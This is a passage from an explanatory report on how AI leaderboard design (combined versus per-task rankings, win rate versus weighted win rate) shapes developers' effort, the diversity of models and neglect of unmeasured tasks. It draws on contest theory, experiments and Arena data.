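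Eichhorn's master's thesis compared two of the same designs in a laboratory. Some participants saw only a ranking on overall performance, and others also saw rankings on each dimension of the task. The overall ranking alone improved performance, while showing both kinds of ranking had a small and insignificant effect. When pay depended on performance, people who saw both kinds did significantly worse than people who saw only the overall ranking. There were hints that they paid too much attention to quantity, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they divided their attention. Both designs lowered the performance of people near the bottom of the overall ranking.

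In both experiments, people did worse or no better when they saw separate rankings as well as a combined one. Two experiments are limited evidence, and a third suggests that the result depends on who is competing. Schreck (2020), in *Volume or value?*, put people in groups of three and let them choose between easy multiplication problems worth 2 points and hard ones worth 8. A simple ranking showed only each person's score, while a detailed one also showed whether the points came from easy or hard problems.

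The best choice of problem depends on the player's ability. In Schreck's numerical example, a weaker player needs 12 seconds for an easy problem and 60 for a hard one, so they earn 10 points a minute on easy problems but only 8 on hard ones. A stronger player, who needs 10 and 35 seconds, earns 12 points a minute on easy problems and 13.7 on hard ones. A weaker player who copies the leader's strategy would earn a fifth fewer points.

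For this reason Schreck predicted that the detailed ranking would harm groups of unequal ability and help groups of similar ability. Instead, evenly matched groups did best with the simple ranking and unevenly matched groups with the detailed one. Details about how others earned their rank can evidently be useful even to people who shouldn't imitate them, and a designer can't safely assume that more detail helps or hurts.

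### When the leader is hard to catch

People can also use a ranking to judge whether it's worth going on. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied this with 96 students in two-player contests. Each contest had only one task, which makes the effect on effort easy to see. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $1 to draw a random score, and the player with the best single score at the end won $10. Players always saw their own scores, and in half the contests a leaderboard also showed the best score so far.

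The chance that a new draw beats a score of $s$ was $e^{-s/8}$. In the last round, the player who is behind (the follower) should pay for a draw as long as

$$10\,e^{-s/8} \ge 1$$

which holds up to a leading score of about 18.4. The leader has less to gain. An extra draw changes the outcome only if both players beat the current best score and the leader's new score is the higher one, so the condition is

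$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-s/8}\right)^2 \ge 1$$

which holds only up to about 6.4. Between those two scores, only the follower should draw. Above 18.4, both should stop.

The students followed much the same pattern, though it was less pronounced. The table gives the share of players who paid for a draw when they could see the leaderboard.

| Best score so far | Leader, round 2 | Follower, round 2 | Leader, round 10 | Follower, round 10 |
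|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | 61% | 70% | 20% | 63% |
| Over 15 | 15% | 56% | 6% | 39% |

Leaders searched less than followers, and both searched less when the leading score was high. The leaderboard reduced the average number of draws per contest from 8.50 to 7.54. The theory had predicted a larger fall, from 8.36 to 6.34, mainly because real followers kept searching when their chances were poor.

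This result depends on the length of the contest. Hudja and colleagues' model predicts that with far more rounds, a leaderboard would increase the number of draws, because followers would have time to catch up. They also cite Lemus and Marshall (2021), whose simulations, based on Kaggle data, suggest that public leaderboards there lead to more and better entries. People therefore lose heart because they have little chance of beating the public score in the time left, not simply because it is public.

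Where people can easily leave, a ranking may drive them away. Barankay's *Rankings and Social Tournaments* describes a crowd-sourcing experiment in which workers' rank did not affect their pay. Workers who learned their rank were less likely to come back than workers who didn't, and were less productive when they worked.

How much people contribute also depends on whom they are ranked against. Leung (2018), in *How do one's peers on a leaderboard affect oneself?*, assigned more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to leaderboards of 10, 20 or 50 people. Users earned one point for rating or tagging a film and three if the film was obscure. On average, users contributed less when their rivals were more active, but in small groups, active rivals led them to contribute more. Leung suggests that people on a short leaderboard compare themselves with the person at the top,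 while people on a long one compare themselves with those ranked near them.

### Status, concern for others, cost and discouragement

People care about status even when a rank brings them nothing else, but they may seek it from more than one audience. The finance professionals saw their ranks privately, so only their opinion of themselves was at stake. At the sweater factory, a worker with a high public rank could lose the goodwill of friends. Status can therefore make people work harder at a ranked task or hold back from it, depending on whose opinion matters to them. Competitive people cared more about the paid puzzles at first, solving more of them than others did in the first ranked round, before anyone had seen a rank. That relationship disappeared in the second round, which Stefan and colleagues tentatively attribute to the ranking displacing people's own competitiveness. However, their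 second-round analysis also adjusts for first-round scores, which alone could hide much of the relationship.

Concern for others did far more than pay to keep participants working on the unranked task. Before the puzzles began, participants rated how important it was to them to raise money for the vaccine. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a share of paid puzzles 26 percentage points lower. Paying €15 per puzzle instead of €10 raised that share by about 8 points, which was not statistically significant, and paying €5 instead of €10 made almost no difference. Without concern for the charity, participants would have had no reason to solve puzzles for it, with or without a ranking.

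When people turn away from a ranked task, where their effort goes depends on whether effort uses up time or money. In a two-minute round, the main limit was time. Neither pay nor the ranking changed the total number of puzzles people solved, so people who shifted towards one task did less of the other. In the drawing contest, players who stopped could keep their money, and total effort fell. More cautious players drew less often. In a version with four players, those prone to the sunk cost fallacy were more likely to keep drawing when they were behind.

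Falling behind is likely to draw people away from unranked work when they have a realistic chance of catching up, and to make them give up on the ranked task when they don't. This could explain why finance professionals with bad ranks put more of their effort into the ranked task, while people in the drawing contest became discouraged. The finance professionals started each round from zero, and a single extra puzzle could lift someone from seventh place to second. In the drawing contest, the leading score stayed in place until somebody beat it.

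## Do combined or separate rankings cause more neglect?

Either design can cause more neglect than the other, depending on how close the competition is. A combined ranking draws effort towards the task where points are easiest to gain. Per-task rankings lead competitors to give up on tasks they can't win and put their effort into those they can. An example with one developer and one rival shows that neither design reliably leaves effort for unmeasured tasks.

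### A developer with 12 units of effort

Suppose a developer has 12 units of effort, each perhaps a week of a team's time, and can only spend whole units. A unit earns 3 points on task A or 1 point on task B. Task C is unmeasured, but some customers care about it, so a unit spent there is worth 1 to the developer. A combined ranking adds up the points on A and B, and first place is worth 20. With per-task rankings, first place on each of A and B is worth 10, so the total reward is the same. Lower places are worth nothing, and a tie doesn't count as a win.

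The rival holds 30 points on A and 4 on B, so the developer needs more than 34 points to top the combined ranking. Putting all 12 units into A gives 36, but moving even one to B gives only 34, so the developer must put everything into A and has nothing left for C. With per-task rankings, winning A would take 11 units and winning B would take 5. The developer doesn't have enough units for both, so it wins B and has 7 left for C.

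If the rival has only 15 points on A, the result reverses, and per-task rankings cause more neglect of C. The developer can top the combined ranking by putting 7 units into A, which leaves 5 for C. With per-task rankings, it can now win A with 6 units and B with 5, which leaves only 1 for C.

| Rival's points on A (with 4 on B) | Combined ranking: units on A, B, C | Per-task rankings: units on A, B, C |
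|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7, 0, 5 | 6, 5, 1 |
| 18 | 8, 0, 4 | 7, 5, 0 |
| 21 | 9, 0, 3 | 0, 5, 7 |
| 30 | 12, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 7 |
| 32 | 0, 0, 12 | 0, 5, 7 |

With a combined ranking, the developer gradually puts less effort into C as the rival gets stronger. Once first place is out of reach, the developer puts all its effort into C. With per-task rankings, the developer shifts its effort when the rival reaches 21 points on A, abandoning that task.

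This pattern has a general explanation. A competitor who leads on every task also has the highest total, so topping the combined ranking never takes more effort than topping every per-task ranking. When a developer would win the combined ranking, per-task rankings can therefore leave more effort for C, the unmeasured work, only if the developer gives up on at least one ranked task because it isn't worth competing on.

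The developer also has to be willing to accept first place on B instead of A. If the value of first place on A exceeded that of first place on B by more than 6, perhaps because most customers look only at the coding table, the developer would win A instead and have 1 unit left for C.

Because the combined ranking adds up points, it leads the developer to neglect B in every row, even though B counts towards the total. If the organiser used mean rank instead and the rival held 15 points on A, the developer would have to win one task and at least draw level on the other. This would take 10 units instead of 7, at least 4 of them on B, leaving fewer for C.

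### Second place, extra rivals and extra rankings

Small changes to the example can reverse the comparison again.

| Rivals' points (A, B) | What has value | Left for C, combined | Left for C, per-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival (15, 4) | First place only | 5 | 1 |
| The same, plus a specialist (3, 12) | First place only | 5 | 6 |
| The same, plus a weaker specialist (3, 5) | First place only | 5 | 0 |
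| A leader (30, 4) and a runner-up (18, 2) | First place only | 0 | 7 |
| A leader (30, 4) and a runner-up (18, 2) | Second place worth 90% of first | 5 | 2 |

A specialist with a low total doesn't affect the race for the combined ranking, but can change the race for B. If the specialist has 12 points on B, the developer gives up on B and has more time for C. If the specialist has only 5, B is still worth winning but takes one more unit, which uses up the last of the budget. A larger field is more likely to include such specialists, so the number of rivals matters more under per-task rankings.

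A valuable second place has opposite effects under the two designs. In the combined ranking, the developer can use 7 units to come second instead of all 12 to come first. Under per-task rankings, the developer returns to task A, which it had abandoned, because second place there is now worth having. It uses 7 units to come second on A and 3 to come second on B.

Extra rankings can take effort from C even when they cover minor tasks. Suppose the organiser adds a table for task D, where each unit of effort earns 1 point and the lone rival with 30 points on A has 2 points. If first place there is also worth 10, the developer uses 3 units to win it, and C gets 4 units instead of 7. But if all the tables share a fixed amount of public attention, adding enough of them will increase the effort that goes to C. With five tables worth 4 each, winning B no longer justifies the 5 units it takes.

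Competitors may also choose where to compete. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) studies competitors who decide both which contest to enter and how hard to try. It cites an earlier model in which larger prizes attract more entrants, but the number of entrants doesn't change how hard each one tries.

### Weights and prize gaps

The example treats the rival's scores as fixed and known. In practice, rivals respond to each other, and luck affects the results. Franckx, D'Amato and Brose (2004), in *Multitask Rank Order Tournaments*, allow for both. Two identical competitors work on several tasks, and an organiser adds up their results using a weight $w_j$ for each task $j$. The higher total wins a prize, and the loser gets a smaller one. If the tasks have independent random errors with variances $\sigma_k^2$, each competitor works on task $j$ until

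$$\text{cost of a little more effort on } j = \frac{G\,w_j}{2\sqrt{\pi\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2}}$$

where $G$ is the gap between the two prizes and the cost is net of any benefit the competitor gets from the work itself. This holds in a symmetric equilibrium, which Franckx and colleagues assume exists.

As in the contest that Haupt and colleagues analysed, only the gap between the prizes matters. With two competitors, making second place more valuable therefore weakens the incentive to work on each ranked task. Doubling all the weights has no effect because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction.

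Under the same formula, a combined ranking needn't lead competitors to neglect B completely. In the 12-unit example, A gets all the effort because each unit spent on it brings the same reward as the last. If extra effort on a task becomes steadily harder, and work on A doesn't change how hard it is to work on B, competitors divide their effort in proportion to the reward. If A's reward is three times B's, they could put three quarters of their effort into A and a quarter into B.

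The same formula lets us compare the two designs. With $n$ equally weighted tasks that have the same random error $\sigma$, a combined ranking with a prize gap of $G$ gives each task a pull of $G/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi n})$. If the organiser splits the same prize money among $n$ separate rankings, the pull on each task is $G/(2n\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$. The pull on each task is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as strong under the combined ranking, or twice as strong with four tasks.

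Separate rankings weaken the incentive to work on the ranked tasks by dividing the prize, while a combined ranking weakens it by adding up more random errors, which makes the winner depend more on luck. *Why pay for jobs (and not for tasks)?* (Czerny, Fosgerau and colleagues, 2019) found that dividing the prize generally has the larger effect when two identical competitors face each other. The paper examined how an employer can get the most effort for its money. But when effort on the ranked tasks comes at the expense of an unmeasured task, the stronger incentive from a combined ranking leads to more neglect of that task.

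The conclusion depends on the fixed prize budget. If every per-task ranking brings as much attention as the combined one would have, separate rankings create stronger incentives by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Whether a new leaderboard category attracts new attention or divides the attention developers already get is an empirical question that cannot be answered with any of these models.

Separate prizes are also useful when one competitor's work affects the results of others, because the organiser can correct for these side effects by setting a different prize gap for each task. Tang and Xu (2024) study this case in *Multiple prizes for multiple tasks*.

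### When one competitor is stronger

A combined ranking motivates much less effort when the competitors are badly matched. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) analyses contests in which the prize depends on how many tasks each of two competitors wins. Suppose that whoever wins most of seven tasks takes the whole prize. Winning a given task then changes the outcome only if the other six split three-three, which has a 31% chance of happening when the competitors are evenly matched. If each task instead carried a seventh of the prize, every win would be worth 14% of it. In the model, effort is proportional to these figures, so evenly matched competitors put in about 2.2 times as much effort under the majority rule.

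If the stronger competitor wins each task 75% of the time, the two competitors split the other six tasks evenly only 13% of the time, and they put in slightly more effort under separate prizes. Their effort is the same under both designs at a win rate of about 74%.

The organiser can also share the prize after a narrow result. With the same 75% odds, the best rule that treats both competitors alike gives the whole prize to a competitor who wins at least six tasks and otherwise splits it equally. This rule produces 37% more effort than the majority rule, because the weaker competitor has a realistic chance of a share and the stronger one has to keep working for a decisive win.

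Fan and colleagues can guarantee these results only if luck plays a large part in each task. With seven tasks, 75% odds in favor of the stronger competitor would then require the same effort to be at least 81 times as burdensome for the weaker one. The direction of the effect seems more useful than the exact crossover point.

Covering more tasks in a combined ranking doesn't necessarily reduce the total effort it absorbs. Clark and Konrad (2005), in *Contests with multi-tasking*, studied equal competitors who win a prize $V$ by winning at least $k$ of $n$ tasks. Each competitor's effort on each task is

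$$\frac{V}{2^{n+1}}\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

In a contest with one task, each competitor spends a quarter of the prize's value. In a best-of-three contest, each spends an eighth on every task, or three eighths in total. In a best-of-five contest, the total rises to 47%. Adding ranked tasks reduces the spending on each one but raises the total, which leaves less for everything else.

### When one competitor falls behind

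In the models above, all the tasks are decided at once. If results arrive one after another, competitors can see who is ahead and adjust. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006; journal version 2009) models a race between two players. The first to win a set number of battles gets an overall prize, and each battle may carry a small prize of its own. The overall prize resembles a combined ranking and the battle prizes resemble per-task rankings, so an organiser that publishes both, as Arena does, offers both kinds of prize. Each battle is an all-pay auction, in which neither player gets their effort back and the one who puts in more always wins.

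Suppose both players value the overall prize at 10. The table shows the average effort of the two together in the next battle.

| Difference in wins still needed | Overall prize only | Overall prize plus 2 for each battle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| One | 0 | 1.2 |
| Two or more | 0 | 2 |

Without battle prizes, a player who falls one win behind an equal opponent gives up, and the leader wins the remaining battles without effort. The player behind could draw level by winning the next battle, but level players compete so hard that, on average, their effort cancels out everything they stand to gain. Drawing level is therefore worth nothing to the player behind, while the leader would fight hard to prevent it.

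With battle prizes, both players have a reason to compete in every battle. Effort is lowest when one player leads by one win, because the leader is still defending the overall prize and wins about 92% of the time. With a larger gap, a single battle no longer affects either player's prospects in the race, so both compete only for the battle prize and each has an even chance of winning it.

Adding per-task rankings to a combined one could therefore keep weaker developers working on ranked tasks after they lose hope of leading overall. That would help those tasks, but developers could take the effort from unmeasured work.

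The model exaggerates how readily competitors give up because it leaves out luck and treats each battle as final, whereas developers can often enter a better AI model later. The students in the drawing contest also kept going longer than theory predicted. But people do abandon parts of a combined contest. In an experiment with best-of-three contests, *Multi‐battle Contests* (2017) found that when the battles were simultaneous, people often competed in only two, although theory predicted that they would compete in all three.

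### Dividing effort without knowing the rival's plan

In Colonel Blotto, a game from 1921, two players divide limited resources among several contests without seeing each other's choices, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. A predictable plan is easy to beat, because the rival can commit slightly more to most contests and concede the rest. Players therefore have to vary how much they commit to each contest.

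In the traditional Colonel Blotto game, unused resources are worthless. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) lets players keep the value of whatever they don't spend. This makes the game a good model of per-task rankings with an unmeasured task C, since a developer can put its remaining effort there.

Suppose a developer with 12 units faces a rival with 18, and there are six per-task rankings. A unit spent elsewhere is again worth 1. Roberson and Kvasov's solution gives these averages:

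| Value of winning each ranking | Developer spends | Rival spends | Chance that the developer puts nothing into a given task | Left for unmeasured work (developer, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 6, 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 0, 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 14.7 | 18% | 0, 3.3 |
| 9 | 12 | 18 | 33% | 0, 0 |

As the rankings become more valuable, the weaker developer runs out of resources first. After that, any remaining unmeasured work comes from the stronger rival. Once the rival starts putting more resources into the ranked tasks than the developer does, the developer abandons some of them to compete properly on the others. It picks the abandoned tasks at random, unlike in the 12-unit example, where the rival's scores are already known and the developer gives up on the task that needs the most resources.

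Doubling the number of rankings from six to twelve, with each still worth 2, raises both sides' spending from 6 to 12, just as doubling the value of each ranking would. But if the organiser divides the same total value among twelve rankings instead of six, average spending doesn't change. In the tournament model, splitting a prize weakened incentives. Separate results depend less on luck than a combined total does, but not by enough to make up for the smaller prizes. In this model, luck plays no part within a contest, and total spending depends only on the rankings' combined value and each side's budget.

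## Does a common ranking make AI models more alike?

Developers that compete in the same ranking may all work on the same tasks and produce models with the same strengths. Users, who can now pick one model for code and another for legal reasoning, would then have less choice. Two theoretical papers from 2026 differ on how likely this is. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, by Donahue and Raghavan, shows that competing for win rate can push developers towards similar models and leave users worse off. Raman and colleagues show that developers with different advantages can keep specialising under a common ranking, and they look for signs of this in Arena's data.

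### Choosing a model for each task

In Donahue and Raghavan's theory, users choose a model separately for each task and sometimes choose badly. If model $m$ gives an answer worth $v_{m,t}$ on task $t$, the chance that a user picks it is

$$p_{m,t} = \frac{e^{v_{m,t}/\beta}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_{j,t}/\beta}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two models. $\beta$ measures how error-prone users are. Users always pick the best model when $\beta$ is close to zero, and pick at random when it is very large. Users' welfare is the average value of the answers they pick, summed over all tasks. A model's win rate is the average chance that a user picks it.

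Because users sometimes pick the weaker model by mistake, improving that model can leave them worse off. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and there is only one task, on which model A's answers are worth 5. If model B's answers are worth 1, users hardly ever pick B and get about 4.9 on average. If B's answers improve to 4, users pick B 27% of the time and their average falls to 4.73.

Adding a model can also affect users differently from replacing one. In another of Donahue and Raghavan's examples, $\beta$ is 2, A is worth 8 on task 1 and 5 on task 2, and B is worth 5 and 8. A new model C is worth 6 and 8.1, a higher total than either. Adding C still lowers users' welfare from 14.91 by a little under 0.1, because C draws some users away from A on task 1 and is barely better than B on task 2. By the same formula, replacing B with C would raise welfare to 15.0, while replacing A with C would lower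 it to 13.7, since no remaining model would be good at task 1.

These results don't depend on the exact formula. Donahue and Raghavan prove that, under mild conditions, no continuous way of choosing can guarantee that adding or improving a model never hurts users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives a similar example in which two platforms each choose which model to offer. When a uniformly strong model becomes available, both platforms adopt it, and users with minority tastes are worse off.

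### Why win rate can favour all-rounders

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of value to divide among a new model's tasks. An existing model is worth 5 on each of two tasks, $\beta$ is 1, and users' welfare is 10 before the new model is released. Donahue and Raghavan compare win rates for budgets of 8 and 12. The last two columns of the table follow from their definitions.

| Budget | Value on tasks 1 and 2 | Win rate | Weighted win rate (total) | Users' welfare |
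|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4, 4 | 27% | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 8, 0 | 48% | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 12 | 6, 6 | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 12, 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

With a budget of 8, the new model is too weak to compete on both tasks, so even a developer that cares only about win rate specialises. With 12, it can beat the existing model on both, and an even split gives a higher win rate than specialising. The best strategy changes at a budget of 10, which is just enough to match the existing model on both tasks.

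Users gain more from specialisation in both cases. Raising the newcomer's value on task 1 from 6 to 12 doubles the value of the answer but lifts the newcomer's win rate there only from 73% to almost 100%. A developer competing for win rate has little reason to improve an answer that already wins.

Donahue and Raghavan prove that a newcomer with a large enough budget always maximises its overall win rate by having the same win rate on every task. To do this, it needs more value on tasks where the existing models are strong, so its profile moves towards theirs.

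Their remedy is to multiply a model's chance of winning each task by the value of its answer:

$$\sum_t p_{m,t}\, v_{m,t}$$

They call this weighted win rate. The weights are the value of the answers, unlike the task weights in Raman and colleagues' formula. Under this rule, the newcomer puts its whole budget into one task. That is also best for users if the budget is large enough, though the newcomer may choose a different task from the one users would prefer. The newcomer also has no reason to withhold worthless answers on the other tasks, where they can distract users from better ones. Even so, Donahue and Raghavan prove that weighted win rate makes users strictly better off whenever competing for plain win rate would lead a newcomer to equalise its win rates.

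### Small changes to existing models

Developers more often improve a model they already have. With two developers, a small improvement on a task raises the win rate there by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}$$

for each unit of added value. If one developer wins with probability $p$, the other wins with probability $1-p$, so this figure is the same for both. Each therefore wants to improve on the task where the contest is closest.

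The next example applies Donahue and Raghavan's formulas to two developers that already have different specialities, with $\beta$ again at 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current value of A, B | 7, 5 | 5, 6.5 |
| Gain in win rate per unit, either developer | 0.105 | 0.149 |
| Gain in weighted win rate per unit, A | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Gain in weighted win rate per unit, B | 0.64 | 1.79 |
| Gain in users' welfare per unit, A | 1.09 | −0.04 |
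| Gain in users' welfare per unit, B | −0.09 | 1.04 |

If the developers compete for win rate, both work on task 2, and users gain 1.00 for each unit that both add. If they compete for weighted win rate, A works on task 1 and B on task 2, and users gain 2.13.

Weighted win rate works this way only if the developers start out different enough. It can also do slightly worse than plain win rate, but with two developers this happens only when one is so far behind on both tasks that any improvement it makes hurts users. Users would then be best off if that developer changed nothing, but neither rule rewards that.

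Donahue and Raghavan tried out the theory on MT-Bench-101, a conversation benchmark with 13 tasks, each scored out of 10. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which beat the other models on most tasks, and simulated a newcomer entering a market of the three weakest models. The newcomer had 120 points to allocate across the tasks, out of a possible 130.

The newcomer maximised its win rate by scoring between 6.06 and 10 points on each task, with lower scores where the competition was weak. It maximised its weighted win rate by scoring 10 on 12 tasks and zero on the thirteenth. The best allocation of points for users was the same, except that the newcomer gave no answer on the thirteenth task. In a separate simulation of small improvements, weighted win rate was at least as good for users as plain win rate for every pair of models.

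A model that excels at 12 of 13 tasks is barely specialized. Donahue and Raghavan also chose the budget of 120 to make the pattern visible. The test uses real scores but simulates the developers' decisions.

Weighted win rate would also be harder to run than an ordinary vote. Users would have to rate how good an answer is, perhaps with one to five stars, and people are often worse at this than at choosing between two answers. The benefits of specialisation depend on users switching between models. But *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) cites research by Demirer and colleagues which found that most firms do the vast majority of their work with a single model. A model that is good at many tasks might serve those firms better.

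### When developers have different advantages

Competition can also lead developers to build different models. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use AI to make content and compete for customers. Producers gain by offering something their rivals don't, so the market favours diverse AI models. A model that does well on a benchmark when tested alone may be worth little in such a market.

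Raman and colleagues keep the common ranking but let developers differ in how well they turn investment into ability. In their two-developer example, two tasks have equal weight, and investments of $x_1$ and $x_2$ give developer $i$ the abilities

$$a_i \log(1+x_1), \qquad b_i \log(1+x_2)$$

Suppose developer 1 works only on task 1, investing $s_1$, and developer 2 works only on task 2, investing $s_2$. Neither has a reason to branch out only if

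$$\frac{a_1 b_2}{a_2 b_1} \ge (1+s_1)(1+s_2)$$

The left side measures how different the developers' advantages are. The right side grows with investment because a speciality has diminishing returns, which make the other task more attractive.

Raman and colleagues give each developer a productivity of 1 on its own task and ¼ on the other, and set the cost of a unit of investment at 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its own speciality, so the left side of the inequality is 16 and the right side is 4. At that point, a little more investment in the speciality would raise a developer's overall win rate by exactly the cost of the investment, while the same investment in the other task would raise it by only half that cost. If each developer were more than half as productive on its weaker task as on its stronger one, it would gain by investing in both, and complete specialisation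 would no longer be an equilibrium.

The two papers largely agree about the reward for winning but differ about how much effort improvement takes. In Donahue and Raghavan's theory, adding a unit of value takes the same effort on every task, so developers add value wherever it wins the most comparisons. In the example with A and B above, A would stay with task 1 if it could improve there at least 43% faster than on task 2. By contrast, Raman and colleagues' theory has an equilibrium in which identical developers build identical AI models.

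However, developers can use different methods and still produce similar models. In another example from the same paper, two rival developers each invest in only one activity, and not the same one, but their models end up with almost the same balance of abilities. Each developer has chosen its most efficient way to improve the capability with 65% of the weight.

### What Arena's ratings show

Raman and colleagues examined Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations. They used the eight categories, out of 28, that had a continuous record since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversation and English.

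A developer's relative strength in a category is its top-rated model's rating in that category, minus the developer's overall strength and the category's average. A positive result means that the developer is relatively good at that category. Of 104 developer-category pairs, 29 had a result with the same sign in all 11 quarters. For example, Anthropic was always relatively weak in English, and Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the expected number of such pairs would be about 0.1. This comparison overstates the evidence for specialities, because a developer's top model can stay the same for several quarters, but the gap is large enough that many of them could be real.

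The profiles of different developers were no more alike on average than when the team shuffled the remainders among developers. This is weak evidence against a common profile, because the subtraction removes any strength that all developers share. If every developer shifted towards coding, the coding average would rise and the remainders would stay the same. The size of the remainders, which is more informative, grew at first and then shrank, so developers' specialities have recently become less pronounced.

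Benchmark scores may show a different trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores on four benchmarks a single general factor could explain. That share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. But the later group has only four models, too few to establish a trend.

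Overall performance has become more even. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between Arena's leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Adding models to a leaderboard narrows such gaps automatically, because more models land near the top and one developer can hold several places. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. The highest-rated of the four would beat the lowest-rated only about 53% of the time.

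Users have also spread out across developers. Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers from their shares of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. That number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Users evidently see enough difference between close rivals that they haven't all settled on one, though OpenRouter handles only part of the market and sometimes chooses the model automatically.

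Whether models write alike is a separate question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026, but not more similar to one another overall. They tend to give similar content in different words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two main clusters. It found more than two clusters on all 12 topics, and attributed much of the measured similarity to the models answering the same prompt.

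### Do developers catch up where they are weak?

Raman and colleagues then asked whether developers improve most in the categories where they trail. They studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model, and fitted

$$\Delta_{ik} = \eta_{ik} + \gamma_{kt} + b\,g_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $\Delta_{ik}$ is developer $i$'s improvement in category $k$, and $g_{ik}$ is its gap to the best rival just before the release. The terms $\eta_{ik}$ and $\gamma_{kt}$ account for the developer's usual improvement in that category and for differences between categories and quarters. The estimate of $b$ is 0.48, so a 10-point larger gap predicts 4.8 points more improvement. Other versions of the analysis give estimates between 0.33 and 0.95, so the sign of $b$ is more certain than its size.

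Regression to the mean could explain part of this. If a model's true coding rating is 1,400 but unlucky votes put it at 1,390, its gap to the leader and its successor's improvement over it both look 10 points too large. Such errors make models appear to catch up even if none have.

Arena publishes the uncertainty of each rating, so the team could subtract the expected effect of these errors. In simplified form, the corrected slope is

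$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta, g) - V_{\text{old}}}{\text{Var}(g) - V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{rival}}}$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{rival}}$ are the error variances of the old model's rating and the rival's. The correction lowers $b$ only from 0.487 to 0.480.

As a check, the team randomly split 116,257 Arena comparisons into two halves and rated the same models separately in each, so any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be noise. The slope was 0.099, well below 0.48, though the check covered only three of the eight categories and four months of votes.

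Neither step removes weaknesses that are real but temporary. A training run may produce a model that is worse at creative writing than its developer's models usually are, and the next model may return to normal. Another of the team's analyses fits this explanation. When an old model was 10 points weaker in a category, its successor was only 3.6 points weaker. The strength of the best rival had no detectable effect, although a stronger leader should have prompted larger improvements if developers were trying to catch up with it.

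Raman and colleagues don't claim that rankings caused any of these patterns. Arena ranked all eight categories throughout, so there is no unranked category for comparison. Developers also learn from each other's methods and sell to many of the same customers, which could close the gaps without a leaderboard. Progress gets harder near the frontier, which helps developers who are behind catch up. The data are consistent with competition for rank, but they would probably look similar if developers cared only about sales.

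### What about unmeasured tasks?

When weaker developers catch up in ranked categories, the effect on their models' performance in unmeasured tasks depends on how they caught up, just as the effect of mathematics training on conversation depended on the training method.

Arena's ratings also measure only the differences between models. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a task and their successors score 50, 51 and 52, the gap between best and worst shrinks by 90% even though all three have got worse. Models could converge this way on an unmeasured task if every developer neglected it.

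Caoui's analysis of Arena votes suggests a possible trade-off. Voters who gave coding and mathematics prompts preferred answers from models that scored well on coding benchmarks, after controlling for other features of the models and answers. For writing and casual conversation, higher coding scores went with less popular answers. The analysis compares existing models, so it doesn't prove that training for code made their writing worse. But a developer that followed only a coding leaderboard wouldn't see such a loss.

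Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of tests. Even among established benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the correlation with its general capability index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so a high overall score can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task.

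A more direct test would measure progress on a task before and after a leaderboard began to rank it, and on similar tasks that stayed unranked. If progress sped up on the newly ranked task and slowed on the others, that would be good evidence that developers had shifted their effort because of the ranking.

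## How easily can each scoring rule be manipulated?

A developer can climb a combined ranking without improving any of its models. How easily it can do so depends on the aggregation rule, and voting theory helps explain why. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Each task's ranking of the models is a ballot, and the aggregation rule combines the ballots into an overall ranking.

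### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. For a leaderboard, the conditions are:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent order, whatever the rankings on the tasks are.
- If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
- No single task always decides the overall order.
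- The order of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each task, not on which other models are present.

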